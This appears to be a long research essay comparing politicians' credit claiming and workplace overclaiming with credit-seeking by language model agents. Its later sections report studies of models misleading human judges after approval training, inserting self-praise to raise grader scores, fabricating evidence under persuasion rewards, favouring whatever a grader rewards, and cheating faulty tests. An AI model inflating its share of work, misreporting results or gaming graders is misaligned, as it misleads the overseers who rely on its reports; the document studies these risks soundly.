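The study that most directly compared the effects of the number of credit-claiming messages and the amount of money claimed sent emails to 1,001 people. Each person received either one message or five, about sums that were either small or a hundred times larger. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how good their representative was at passing laws that helped the district.

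| Messages | Total claimed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| One | $15,000 | 4.24 |
| One | $1.5 million | 4.43 |
| Five | $176,000 | 4.72 |
| Five | $17.6 million | 4.86 |

Five small credit claims worked better than one large claim for more than eight times as much money, and they also scored 5.6 points higher on the warmth scale.

Gerber, Patashnik and Tucker (2022) point out that voters who ignore the size of a grant may not care about its size, or may not know what counts as large. The email experiment gives some support to the second explanation. People remembered roughly which sums were bigger, although those who had read about $17.6 million recalled less than a seventh of that amount. They probably lacked any sense of what the money would do for a fire station. A grader who can't tell a hard fix from an easy one may likewise give more credit for five small fixes listed separately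 than for one that saved the program.

These experiments measured opinions, not votes, and only up to a few days after the first message. Outside the experiments, Grimmer and colleagues found that legislators who claimed credit more often in their press releases had somewhat higher ratings among their constituents. That fits the experimental results, but such legislators may differ in other ways that affect their ratings.

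### Credit for other people's work

An American programme that gives grants to fire departments shows how a politician can gain undeserved credit without saying anything false. A computer scores the applications, a panel of fire chiefs scores those that pass, and members of Congress have almost no influence on the outcome. Officials told Grimmer and colleagues that they send the results to congressional offices two or three days before publishing them, so that members will remember the programme when they vote on its budget. The members then "announce" the grants, and readers infer that the members helped secure them.

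The researchers tested those conclusions on 316 people, who rated from 0 to 100 how responsible a representative was for a grant. A representative who had "secured" the money scored 68, and one who had merely "announced" it scored 61. Other participants also read a short explanation of how the money had been awarded. Among those told that experts had chosen the winners and informed the representative afterwards, the score for announcing fell to 45. Among those told that the representative had written the grant into a bill, the score for securing hardly changed. The explanation helped readers tell an earned claim from an unearned one, though 45 is still high for someone who only passed on the news. A repeat with 1,048 people and their actual representatives showed the same pattern, but with the explanation, the gap between announcing and securing was only 8 points, compared with 24 in the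 original.

Cruz and Schneider (2016), in *Foreign Aid and Undeserved Credit Claiming*, looked for the effect of credit claiming in election results. They studied a $182 million development programme in the Philippines, funded by the World Bank and the national government, that paid for village roads, clinics and schools. Its designers tried to keep local politicians out by using a poverty formula to choose municipalities, sending the money straight to village bank accounts, and giving mayors no vote on which projects to build. Even so, Cruz and Schneider estimate that a municipality's participation raised the chance that its mayor or a relative would win the 2007 election from 59% to 71%.

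Cruz and Schneider still found the advantage in municipalities where officials had announced the programme but not yet paid anything out, which suggests that mayors did not gain it by diverting the money to buy support. Mayors visited participating villages 55% more often than other villages, while midwives, who have no votes to win, showed no clear increase. Mayors also put up billboards with their own portraits, and one politician got round a ban on naming roads after serving politicians by naming one after a late father with the same surname.

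The formula favoured poor places, so the municipalities in the programme already differed from the rest. But the advantage did not appear in elections before the programme started, and it remained in a comparison of municipalities close to the cutoff. The mayors probably gained votes from a programme they had not brought about.

*Does Development Aid Undermine Political Accountability?* (Guiteras and Mobarak, 2016) avoided the problem of unequal starting points by assigning aid at random. The trial, in Bangladesh, offered subsidies for better sanitation to some of 346 communities (about 16,600 households in total). Where people could not tell what part their local leader had played, those who benefited gave the leader credit, and leaders spent more time in those areas. Where a public lottery decided which households got a subsidy, the winners gave the leader no more credit than the losers.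 When the researchers later told some recipients that outside organisations had run and paid for the programme, the extra credit disappeared.

Information did not always work so well in the Philippines. In a survey of two other provinces, people correctly said that the mayor had not funded 608 local projects, but still believed that the mayor had got 39% of them started. Cruz and Schneider suggest that people used to political favours expect connections to matter whatever the rules say. Correcting a false impression therefore requires information about who caused the result. A list of which agent wrote each file in the receipts program would not show the grader that the checker had found the currency fault.

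### Avoiding blame

Weaver argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Fear of blame leads to different behavior than a desire for credit would, such as keeping an awkward question off the agenda, passing the decision to somebody else, finding a scapegoat, or switching from an unpopular position to the popular one, all of which are Weaver's examples.

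Many of the ways politicians avoid blame make them less visible. If a grader penalizes faults more than it rewards successes, an agent that cares about its standing may likewise avoid being noticed. The coder might ask the planner to approve every risky choice, or leave a difficult currency unsupported and never mention it. An evaluator who looked only for boasting would miss this behavior, although both come from the agent's concern for its credit.

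### When an undeserved claim pays

Suppose a politician gains g in credit if an undeserved claim goes unchallenged and loses L if someone exposes it. If the chance of exposure is p and making the claim costs c, the claim pays on average when

(1 − p)g − pL > c.

With a gain of 10, a loss of 40 and no cost, it pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%.

The gain is large when the audience sees announcements but not contributions. This was true of the fire grants, and explaining how they were awarded removed part of the gain. Publishing more records may not reduce it. After 2006 Congress began to record which member had requested each earmark, a sum set aside for a particular local project. The reform was meant to expose favours to donors, but Grimmer and colleagues suspect that it made requests more valuable, because members could now point to an official record of them.

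Claiming credit usually takes little effort. A politician can put out a press release in an hour or visit a building site in an afternoon. A language model agent can claim credit by adding one sentence to a report it has to write anyway.

Rivals may rarely expose exaggerated claims, even when they would seem to gain from doing so. *Three Essays on Information and Accountability in American Politics* (Hanley, 2022) uses a mathematical model of credit claiming in an election to prove that challenging such claims is worthwhile less often than one might expect. A politician caught in a lie may also lose credit for earlier achievements. Careful wording reduces this risk, because a politician who only "announced" a grant has said nothing untrue.

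Critics can make a credit claim hurt the person who made it without disputing who did the work. Grimmer and colleagues showed people a claim together with criticism of the spending's effect on the budget. Legislators who had claimed credit more often in real life got lower ratings for bringing in money, because their reputation for spending had become a liability.

### The case for letting politicians claim credit

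Most voters would never hear about a local grant if nobody claimed credit for it, so they could not reward the legislators who do good work. Claims also let voters object to spending they dislike. In another experiment by Grimmer and colleagues, liberals' approval of a representative rose by 53 percentage points when he or she claimed credit for money for Planned Parenthood, which provides reproductive health care, and fell by 23 points when the money was for a gun range. Voters who ignore the size of a grant can still push legislators toward projects they like.

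Giving legislators credit even for requesting money may be useful. A legislator can work hard for a project and still lose it for reasons outside anyone's control, so one who got credit only for money that arrived might stop trying. Grimmer and colleagues add that politicians can't rely on requests alone forever, because local officials notice when nothing is built.

Undeserved credit can also protect good programmes. Members of Congress who announced more fire grants were more likely to vote against cutting the programme, which awards grants largely on merit. The Philippine programme built infrastructure for 25% to 30% less than national agencies did. Cruz and Schneider suggest that aid might work better if donors gave local politicians a way to take part and earn some credit.

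These are good reasons not to silence politicians, but they don't make the claims accurate. Voters in the Philippines could learn nothing about a mayor's ability from the mayor's billboard, because a formula had chosen the municipality. Voters can learn from claims who did the work only if people who contributed more also claim more, or if voters can tell earned claims from unearned ones. The explanations in the fire grant experiment helped voters do so without stopping anyone from speaking. Agents on the receipts team also need to be able to say who did what, because otherwise a grader who reads only the final report would not learn of the checker's discovery.

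### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The comparison holds best for the audience. A human grader may share the habits found in the experiments on voters, such as rewarding the number of claims more than their size. A model grader might respond differently, and the political studies provide no evidence on that.

The comparison with politicians is weaker on motive. Over a career, legislators remember what worked, face the same voters again, and can lose a reputation that took years to build. A language model agent may finish its task, keep no memory of it and never encounter the same grader again, so it may have nothing to gain from credit and nothing to lose if its credit-seeking is exposed later. Some agents are closer to politicians, for instance if they keep notes between tasks or if a developer uses past ratings to decide which agents to deploy.

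An agent without a career can learn to claim credit in training without ever working out that claims raise its score. The inequality above then describes the average effect of a claim on the score. Exposure counts only if it happens before the grader gives that score, or if someone feeds a fault discovered later back into training.

Mayhew's theory describes people who pursue a goal, so it predicts that an agent will claim credit when a grader is going to rate it individually, as politicians do before an election. Training could also produce a fixed habit of self-praise, which the theory does not predict.

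Developers can also check claims in ways that voters cannot. A developer can rerun the receipts team without the coder, whereas no one can rerun the last Congress without one of its members. The developer can also compare the coder's report with the messages the agents exchanged. Suppose an undeserved claim gains 10 points when it succeeds and loses 40 when a check exposes it. If the checks are reliable, examining one report in four before giving the score would make such claims lose points on average.

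## Overclaiming and visible effort in organizations

People in ordinary work teams often claim too much credit without knowing it, because they remember their own work better than anyone else's. They also claim credit, and choose the tasks that earn it, because credit brings rewards. A mayor who puts up a billboard beside a road that someone else paid for, for example, is presumably claiming credit on purpose. Better information can correct an honest mistake, but it doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate that these rewards create.

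### Claims that add up to more than 100%

John Lennon said he wrote 70% of the lyrics of "Eleanor Rigby", and Paul McCartney said he wrote 80%. *Who's Really Doing the Work* (Schroeder, 2017) uses the song as an example of overclaiming. The shares add up to 150%, so even without knowing who wrote which line, we can tell that at least one of them claimed too much, though not which one.

In 1979 Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly applied this check to married couples by asking each spouse to rate their own contribution to household activities such as shopping, child care and financial decisions. According to Schroeder, the couples' claims added up to 103% on average, a small excess. But spouses also overestimated their share in starting arguments and messing up the house, where someone only trying to look good would have claimed less.

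Schroeder, Caruso and Epley (2016), in *Many hands make overlooked work*, predicted that overclaiming would grow with the size of the group, because a larger group leaves more of other people's work to overlook. They tested this in two field studies and two experiments:

| Setting | Group size | Sum of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of psychology articles, rating only themselves | 3 | 205% |
| Authors of psychology articles, rating only themselves | 6 | 261% |
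| MBA study groups | 8 or more | over 140% |
| Handgrip contest | 3 | 104% |
| Handgrip contest | 6 | 114% |
| Groups that people recalled from their own lives | small | 141% |
| Groups that people recalled from their own lives | large | 171% |

The highest totals are the least reliable. An earlier analysis of the same authors found an average of 140%, and the larger figures depend on claims that the researchers imputed for first authors. The totals for the recalled groups must be projections from one person's claim, because each of the 1,962 online participants described a group whose other members took no part. Neither the authors nor the students were randomly assigned to large or small groups.

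The handgrip contest avoids these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 339 visitors to a Chicago museum to teams of three or six. Each person had one minute to squeeze a handgrip that counted the squeezes, and then estimated their own percentage of the team's total. Self-esteem probably doesn't explain the excess, since few people care how well they squeeze a handgrip.

In most teams, members' claimed shares can total more than 100% without any error about who did what. Three coauthors may each believe, correctly, that the paper would have failed without them, as in the receipts team, and may answer on that basis when asked for their share. The handgrip contest also rules out this explanation, because a team's total is the sum of its members' squeezes. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value therefore agree on each member's contribution, so claims that total more than 100% must involve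 a mistake.

Overclaiming per person was modest. It was greatest in six-person teams whose members rated only themselves, where the claims added up to 122.8%. The average member of these teams claimed about 20%, while the average share was about 17%. An evaluator who heard from only one member would hardly notice the difference.

### Why people remember their own work better

People see all of their own work and only part of everyone else's. Someone who spends an afternoon fixing a fault remembers the three approaches that failed, while a colleague sees only a one-line correction. According to UCLA Anderson Review, people's estimates of their share depend partly on the information available to them. Schroeder adds that people tend to sort the work into what "I" did and what "they" did, treating five colleagues as a single entity.

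The study of recalled groups suggests that people also err when they convert their sense of how much work they did into a share of the total. Participants rated how much work they had done on a scale from none to all of it, and also gave their share as a percentage. When nothing reminded them of the other members, the percentage mostly followed the rating, so people who had worked hard claimed a high percentage without allowing enough for how many others had also worked hard. In large groups, the claims of members who rated only themselves projected to a total of 236%.

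Reminding people of their teammates reduced how much they claimed for themselves. Members of the handgrip teams claimed less when they estimated each teammate's share before their own. They may simply have noticed that the numbers should add up to 100, so the MBA study included a version that ruled this out. Some students stated their group's size and listed its members' names before rating themselves, but didn't give anyone else a number. They still claimed significantly less than students who received no reminder.

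People at the edge of a team, such as managers, seem to make overclaiming worse. In one experiment, groups of three people who did the work directly together claimed about 110% of the credit, while groups of two such people and a manager claimed about 120%. A manager who planned the work and a worker who carried it out could both count the same achievement, and so could a planner agent and a coder agent.

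Honest overclaiming of this kind would persist in the name test, because a person with a faulty memory gives the same answer no matter who will read it, but it should shrink when the person receives a full record of what the others did. Credit-seeking should persist despite the full record and shrink when the name is removed. Language models may or may not misjudge their own share as people do, since what they "remember" depends on which messages the workflow gives them.

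### Flattering oneself by flattering a partner

People's misjudgments do not always disadvantage their teammates. *New study shows how we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (University of Portsmouth, 2024) describes an experiment by Coutts, Gerhards and Murad with 426 students. Each student took a quiz and was then paired with either another student or a virtual robot. The students learned how the pair had done and estimated their own performance and their partner's. Later they could switch to a different partner, chosen at random.

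Students with a human partner gave good news about themselves and their partner more weight than bad news. As a result, they overrated both and hesitated to switch partners, even when a new one might have been better. Students paired with the robot weighed good and bad news about equally and held more accurate beliefs.

A biased team member can harm the team by staying in a weak partnership, even without taking anyone's credit. An evaluator who looked only for members who belittle their colleagues would miss this harm.

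Human teams also have a check on exaggeration that a grader of the receipts team lacks. Research by Schroeder and Derek Schatz suggests that collaborators don't believe overclaimers did as much as they say, even when the overclaimers might have done extra work. People regard deliberate overclaimers as dishonest and manipulative. The collaborators' opinions protect the team only if they reach whoever hands out the rewards.

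### When extra effort does not pay

Even people who know exactly what they contributed may have a reason to contribute less than they should. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose some extra effort would raise the value of the team's result by Δ and cost the person making it c. If that person receives a fraction s of the gain, the effort is worth making for the team but not for the individual whenever

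sΔ < c < Δ.

For example, suppose three freelancers split a fee equally. Each could spend an evening on improvements that would add $60 to the fee, and each values a free evening at $30. Whoever does the work would receive only $20 of the added $60, so nobody does it. If all three did the work, the fee would rise by $180 and each would be $30 better off, even after accounting for the lost evening.

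Changing the shares cannot solve the problem for everyone. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmström's paper, gives the proof in detail. The proof assumes that members care only about their pay and their own effort, and that pay can depend only on the team's total output because nobody can observe anyone else's effort. Then no rule that always pays out the whole output can make everyone choose the most efficient level of effort.

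This is because a fall in output could be anyone's fault. To deter shirking, the rule has to cut every member's pay by more than that member saves by working less. At the efficient level of effort, each of the three freelancers must therefore lose about a dollar for every dollar the fee falls. Their total pay would have to fall by about three dollars, but a rule that pays out the whole fee can cut it by only one.

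One solution is to withhold pay when a project falls short. If the efficient project is worth $600 and takes $100 worth of effort from each freelancer, a client could promise each of them $150 for the full result and nothing for anything less. A freelancer who shirks saves at most $100 and loses $150. But someone outside the team has to keep the withheld money, and members lose their pay even if bad luck caused the shortfall. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that such contracts do not generally produce efficient effort when members dislike risk. His alternative, a "massacre" contract, punishes all but one member after a poor result. It works in more cases than any other contract that pays out the whole output.

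For language model agents, the problem depends on how the developer sets the reward. Under joint reward, the developer can give all three agents 90 points for a result of 90, because points don't run out as a fee does. Each agent then gains the full Δ from its own improvement. If agents still idle under joint reward, there must be another cause, such as the term favouring short exchanges that Zhang and colleagues found in their training formula. The problem returns if the developer divides a fixed total among the agents. Under the Shapley value, an agent keeps only a third of any gain that requires all three, so it may earn more by working on something else.

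### Ten hours of writing or checking

Employers often respond to free-riding by rewarding work they can trace to one person. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how this can go wrong when some parts of a job are easier to measure than others. Its opening example is teachers' pay. If pay depends on test scores, teachers may work harder, but they may also neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of what the test covers.

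Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between writing a report and checking a program. An hour of writing adds 1 point to the team's result and earns the agent 2 points from the grader. An hour of checking adds 3 points to the result but earns the agent 0.5, because the grader rarely sees the checking.

| Hours writing | Hours checking | Team result | Agent's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
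| 5 | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 5 |

Every hour that the agent moves from checking to writing raises its grade by 1.5 and lowers the result by 2. An agent that wants the best grade spends all ten hours writing. The team then gets a third of what it could have had, even though the agent works just as long as before and tells no lies.

An obvious remedy is to reward checking more. If the grader cannot see checking at all, the only way to encourage it is to reward writing less. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate of reward for the visible task. When the visible task can be measured without error, their formula reduces to

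α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the visible and the hidden task. The fraction compares two properties of the worker's costs, and it equals the amount of hidden work that each extra unit of visible work displaces. So the reward should be the value of the visible work minus the value of the hidden work that it crowds out. In the example, writing displaces checking hour for hour, and the formula gives 1 − 3 = −2. A grader who can't impose penalties for writing should then give it no reward.

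The fraction can also be negative. If writing an explanation of the program makes its faults easier to find, an hour of writing leads to more checking, and the best reward for writing is higher than the value of the writing itself. The case against rewarding visible work therefore depends on writing and checking competing for the same time.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why so many contracts pay a fixed wage. A homeowner can easily tell whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder took enough care. If the job is worthless without care, and a bonus for speed would make the builder focus only on speed, the homeowner is better off offering no bonus, assuming the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without one. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to employees who divide their time between individual projects and teamwork. They warn that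 rewarding the individual projects is dangerous when nobody can tell who contributed what to the team.

A developer cannot copy the fixed wage directly. An employee on a fixed wage may still do a good job out of habit or interest, but if every training run earns the same reward, training reinforces nothing and the model keeps the habits it already had. Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies applies better to models. They show that an employer should put easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, and offer strong incentives only in the first. In the receipts team, one agent could write the final report and leave all the checking to the others, so that time spent impressing the grader would not reduce the time spent finding faults.

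Pay in fast-food chains fits the model. Franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically receive no explicit incentive pay. Unlike managers, franchisees also own the restaurant's long-term value, which gives them a reason not to neglect it for this month's sales. This is only weak evidence for the model, because franchisees and managers also differ in other ways.

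### Effort aimed at the person who decides

In the ten-hour example, the agent does useful work of the wrong kind. People can also try to influence the decision maker directly, for example through flattery, favours or lobbying. *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (Milgrom, 1988) describes how employees waste time on this whenever managers have discretion over decisions that affect them.

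Milgrom and John Roberts took the idea further in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990). They define influence costs as the losses that arise when members of an organisation try to sway its decisions for their own benefit, including losses from the resulting bad decisions and from guarding against them. Even an honest and intelligent manager cannot avoid these costs by announcing that they will ignore lobbying. Employees don't believe the announcement because they know that once they have gathered relevant information, the organisation benefits from using it.

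A developer choosing which agents to keep is in the same position. The developer needs to know why the program fails on Swiss receipts, and the coder explains this in the same report where it describes its own work, so the developer can't simply ignore what the coder writes about itself.

A field experiment in China measured influence activity among 3,700 college graduates whom a government programme had hired as junior civil servants in rural townships. Each worked under two leaders, one from the Communist Party and one from the administration, and a good evaluation could lead to a permanent post. According to VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), the researchers randomly chose one of the two leaders to evaluate each employee. They told some employees at the start of the year which leader it would be, and kept it secret from the others until the end. The leaders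 did not know until then either.

Two leaders rated each employee on a seven-point scale, and one of them was randomly chosen as the evaluator. When employees knew who the evaluator was, that leader rated them 0.22 points higher than the other leader did, compared with 0.02 points higher when they did not know. Because the choice was random, the employees must have been doing something to please the evaluator in particular. Their colleagues noticed this, and when asked which leader would be more positive, 57% picked the evaluator without knowing who it was.

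De Janvry, He and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, found that besides flattering their evaluator, employees moved some of their effort toward tasks that the evaluator considered important and could observe. The grader in the ten-hour example would cause the same shift.

Hiding the evaluator's identity improved overall work. Colleagues rated employees' performance at 5.34 out of 7 when the evaluator's identity was secret and 5.12 when it was not. Employees who did not know their evaluator also earned 2.4% more per month, because they took on more overtime and night shifts. Neither measure directly captures what the township gained, since colleagues can be mistaken and night shifts are fairly visible work. But the two measures agree, and random assignment makes other explanations unlikely.

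This experiment is the closest that research on organisations comes to the name test. The researchers changed what employees knew about their audience, kept their duties the same, and found that behaviour changed. Employees still had a reason to make a good impression. Those who did not know which leader would evaluate them could still win a permanent post, but they had to do work that both leaders would value.

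### Collaborating for the credit

Milgrom recommends limiting managers' discretion over decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the organisation. The order of names on a joint publication is one such decision. Economists by convention list authors alphabetically, so nobody can gain a better place by lobbying. But the convention does not divide credit accurately, and researchers used it to test whether people collaborate for the sake of credit.

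INSEAD Knowledge's *Detrimental Collaborations* summarises a study of the publication records of 1,164 economists who did not yet have tenure. Each author of a two-author paper received an estimated 79% of the credit that a sole author would get, so the pair together received about 158%. The excess here came from the people awarding the credit, and no author had to claim anything.

Economists with surnames from A to M received an estimated 82% credit for joint papers, and those from N to Z received 68%. Economists late in the alphabet also collaborated less, as expected if credit affects the decision to collaborate. When this difference in credit led someone to write a joint paper instead of a solo one, the author's citations fell by an estimated 47%, or about seven a year from an average of 14.

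That figure applies only to collaborations that an author chose for the extra credit. Joint work in general may well produce better papers. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, and surnames can reflect family origins that affect a career in other ways. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if economists choose projects only for the quality of the result.

The same incentive could arise in a multi-agent workflow where agents choose whom to involve. If a grader gives each agent named on a successful job most of the credit, an agent gains by joining as many jobs as possible, even those that a single agent would have done better. Agents could do this without making a false claim in any report.

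### When recognition helps

The wish for recognition can also make people work harder at what their employer needs. The employees in China wanted a permanent post, and according to VoxDev many of them tried to earn one through better work as well as influence activities. In a simpler job, the way to win recognition can be to do the job well. For example, if an employer promises a thank-you card to whoever correctly enters the most records into a database, anyone who wants the card has to type quickly and accurately.

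Data entry is nearly a single task, with output that anyone can count, so the multitask model gives little reason to fear that the card will draw effort away from hidden work. If the employer instead thanks the best workers without announcing it beforehand, nobody can spend the day seeking thanks, but the surprise can encourage only later work.

Most jobs mix visible and hidden work, and in these jobs recognition may increase total effort while directing it to the wrong tasks. Suppose that a worker in the ten-hour example would do only three hours of checking without a grade, for a result of 9. With a grade at stake, the worker writes for ten hours and the result is 10, so even recognition for the wrong task helps slightly. If the worker would have done four hours of checking without a grade, the result would have been 12, and recognition does harm.

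An employer can shift this balance by keeping the evaluator's identity secret, as in China, or by finding a way to see the hidden work. Recognition is less useful to a developer as a way to get more effort. If an agent will work its full ten hours whether or not anyone praises it, praise can change only how it uses that time.

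## Whether training on approval rewards visible contribution

Employees seek recognition because pay and promotion may follow. A language model has no career of that kind, so if it seeks credit, it probably learned to, either by imitating people or because its training rewarded the behaviour. The argument that approval training rewards it has five premises:

1. Evaluators reward what they can see.
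2. Visible signs of contribution can win approval without improving the outcome.
3. Approval training reinforces those signs.
4. The resulting habit carries over when the model works in a team.
5. Nothing in the training of teams removes it.

There is strong evidence that training on a grader's approval can teach a model to look right when it is wrong. There is much less evidence that it teaches a model to look responsible for a team's success, because most of the experiments test a model without teammates.

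### What graders reward

People with little time tend to approve work that looks right on the points they can check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. Human judges had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, or ten minutes for a program. Training raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct work barely changed. The judges accepted 30% of wrong programs before training and 48% afterwards.

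The models did this without boasting. On the passages, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. Their programs became harder to read but passed the few simple tests that the judges wrote. Wen and colleagues had designed the training reward for programs to resemble these judges, so it depended only on the two simplest tests in the set. When the researchers trained the models on full correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. So most of the harm came from the weak check, not from reinforcement learning itself.

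Models that act as graders have similar weaknesses, and in one case the trained model learned something close to claiming credit. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict what a computer would return after a command, with another model scoring most of the predictions. The trained model began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. This was self-praise, but the model had no teammate to take credit from.

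*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measures how far approval can diverge from correctness. A model answered school maths problems and was trained with its own verdicts on the answers as the reward. In three of five runs, the share of answers it approved rose from 65% to 81–86%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 24%. In the other two runs, approval fell slightly. The gap did not open when the reward came from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer.

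None of these experiments varied who got the credit. The voter experiments make it plausible that a grader would reward the coder for claiming the checker's discovery, but testing this directly would require comparing reports that differ only in that claim.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Suppose graders do slightly prefer reports that claim credit. Shapira and colleagues derived how approval training enlarges a preference of this kind. They were studying agreement with users' false beliefs, but the derivation holds for any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't. For credit claims it gives

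change in the rate of claims = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the share of reports that contained a claim before training. m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over reports with and without a claim, where r is the reward model's score and β sets how strongly training favors high scores. Z is the same average over all reports.

If the coder claims sole credit in 20% of its reports, and each claim raises the score by one point, the rate rises to 40% at β = 1 and to 65% at β = 2. If each claim instead lowers the score by one point, the rate falls to 8% at β = 1. A model that never makes such claims (p = 0) stays at zero, so in this analysis training strengthens the tendency only if it already exists. Coding agents do show some tendency of this kind, since the audit of bug reports found that they sometimes present a user's suggestion as their own idea.

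Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction for agreement. For each question in which a user stated a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer agree with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. The same procedure would work for credit claims and needs only reward models and pairs of reports.

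Raters could also push training against credit claims without objecting to most of them. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, what matters is the average strength of the raters' preferences, measured in log-odds. Suppose that in nine pairs of reports out of ten, raters cannot check the claim and choose the boastful report 55% of the time. In the tenth pair they can see that the claim is false, and they choose the honest report 98% of the time. The average is

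0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 3.89 = −0.21,

so the learned reward would favour the honest reports. This works only if the reward model can itself tell which claims are false. One that cannot would see boastful reports winning 49.7% of the comparisons and learn almost nothing about boasting either way.

### Training for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what models learn when they compete for approval. They instructed two models with about 8 billion parameters each to write truthful sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers, all GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose between two versions of each message, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. The table gives the results of a variant in which they also trained the models to predict the readers' comments. False content means misrepresentation in the sales pitches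 and disinformation in the other messages, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

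False content increased in five of the six rows. The increases can sound larger than they are. El and Zou report the last row, for example, as a rise of 188.6%. Their summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose only from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches.

Human readers also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, as simulated readers had, choosing them over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The Llama model's social media posts are an exception to the
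 loss of accuracy, since they became both more popular and more accurate, so an audience's approval does not always favour falsehood.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a setting where false claims are easier to identify. The study used historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A model acting as prosecutor had three turns to persuade another model, acting as a juror, to convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Against a juror who started at 10%, a 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

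Honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. But the reward was the same whichever method changed the juror's belief, so training could strengthen fabrication as well as honest argument.

Wei and colleagues then asked the prosecutors whether fabricated claims were true. Later versions were worse than earlier ones at recognising these claims as false. A coder trained this way might overclaim without showing any sign that it could tell the claim was wrong, so asking it to check its own report would be a poor safeguard.

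Both studies concern claims about products, news or evidence, which compete with another message or with nothing. They show that rewarding approval can reinforce false claims, which the argument about credit requires, but not that models learn to inflate their own part in shared work.

### Models that train alone

Developers have mostly trained models individually, so few models have had the chance to learn that outshining a teammate is rewarded. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed the public record up to May 2026. By then, Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, had described training an agent to coordinate a team. OpenAI and Anthropic had documented products in which many agents work in parallel, but had not disclosed whether they train the coordination. Moonshot trained only the coordinator and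 kept the other agents' weights fixed, according to *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026).

This objection is a good reason to doubt that models have learned rivalry, but a weaker reason to doubt that they bring conspicuous habits into a team, because trained behaviour often carries over to other tasks. In the persuasion experiment, models trained only on trials also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice.

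In another test, Højmark and colleagues taught checkpoints of o3 about conflicting preferences, for example that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, or the reverse. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, it affected the code about as much in later checkpoints as in earlier ones. Quotation marks make no difference to whether a program works, so the checkpoints seem to have acquired a general tendency to follow whatever they believe the grader rewards. If a model with this tendency believes that graders reward conspicuous work, it will seek credit even if it has never trained in a team. But this training run was meant to improve capabilities, so it is only indirect evidence about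 training on human approval.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) compares lone agents with teams on programming problems that included one faulty test, which agents could pass only by breaking the instructions. Only 7% of lone agents cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The difference came from a sentence telling the teams that a program would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

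So a hint about what gets accepted caused the first-round cheating, not the presence of teammates. Claiming credit is a different behaviour from cheating on tests, but it may depend on similar hints. The coder might share credit fairly until the developer mentions that graders like strong individual contributions.

### Three agents and a weak grader

The closest experiment to the receipts team is Park's 2026 Stanford course project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*. Park trained teams of three agents, each an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to solve coding problems. The agents discussed a problem in a channel that Park had told them was private, and then submitted code. A weaker grader, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, read the discussion and the code and gave a score from 0 to 1, which served as the reward. The grader never saw the tests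 that check whether the code works. Park ran those separately and did not use the results in training.

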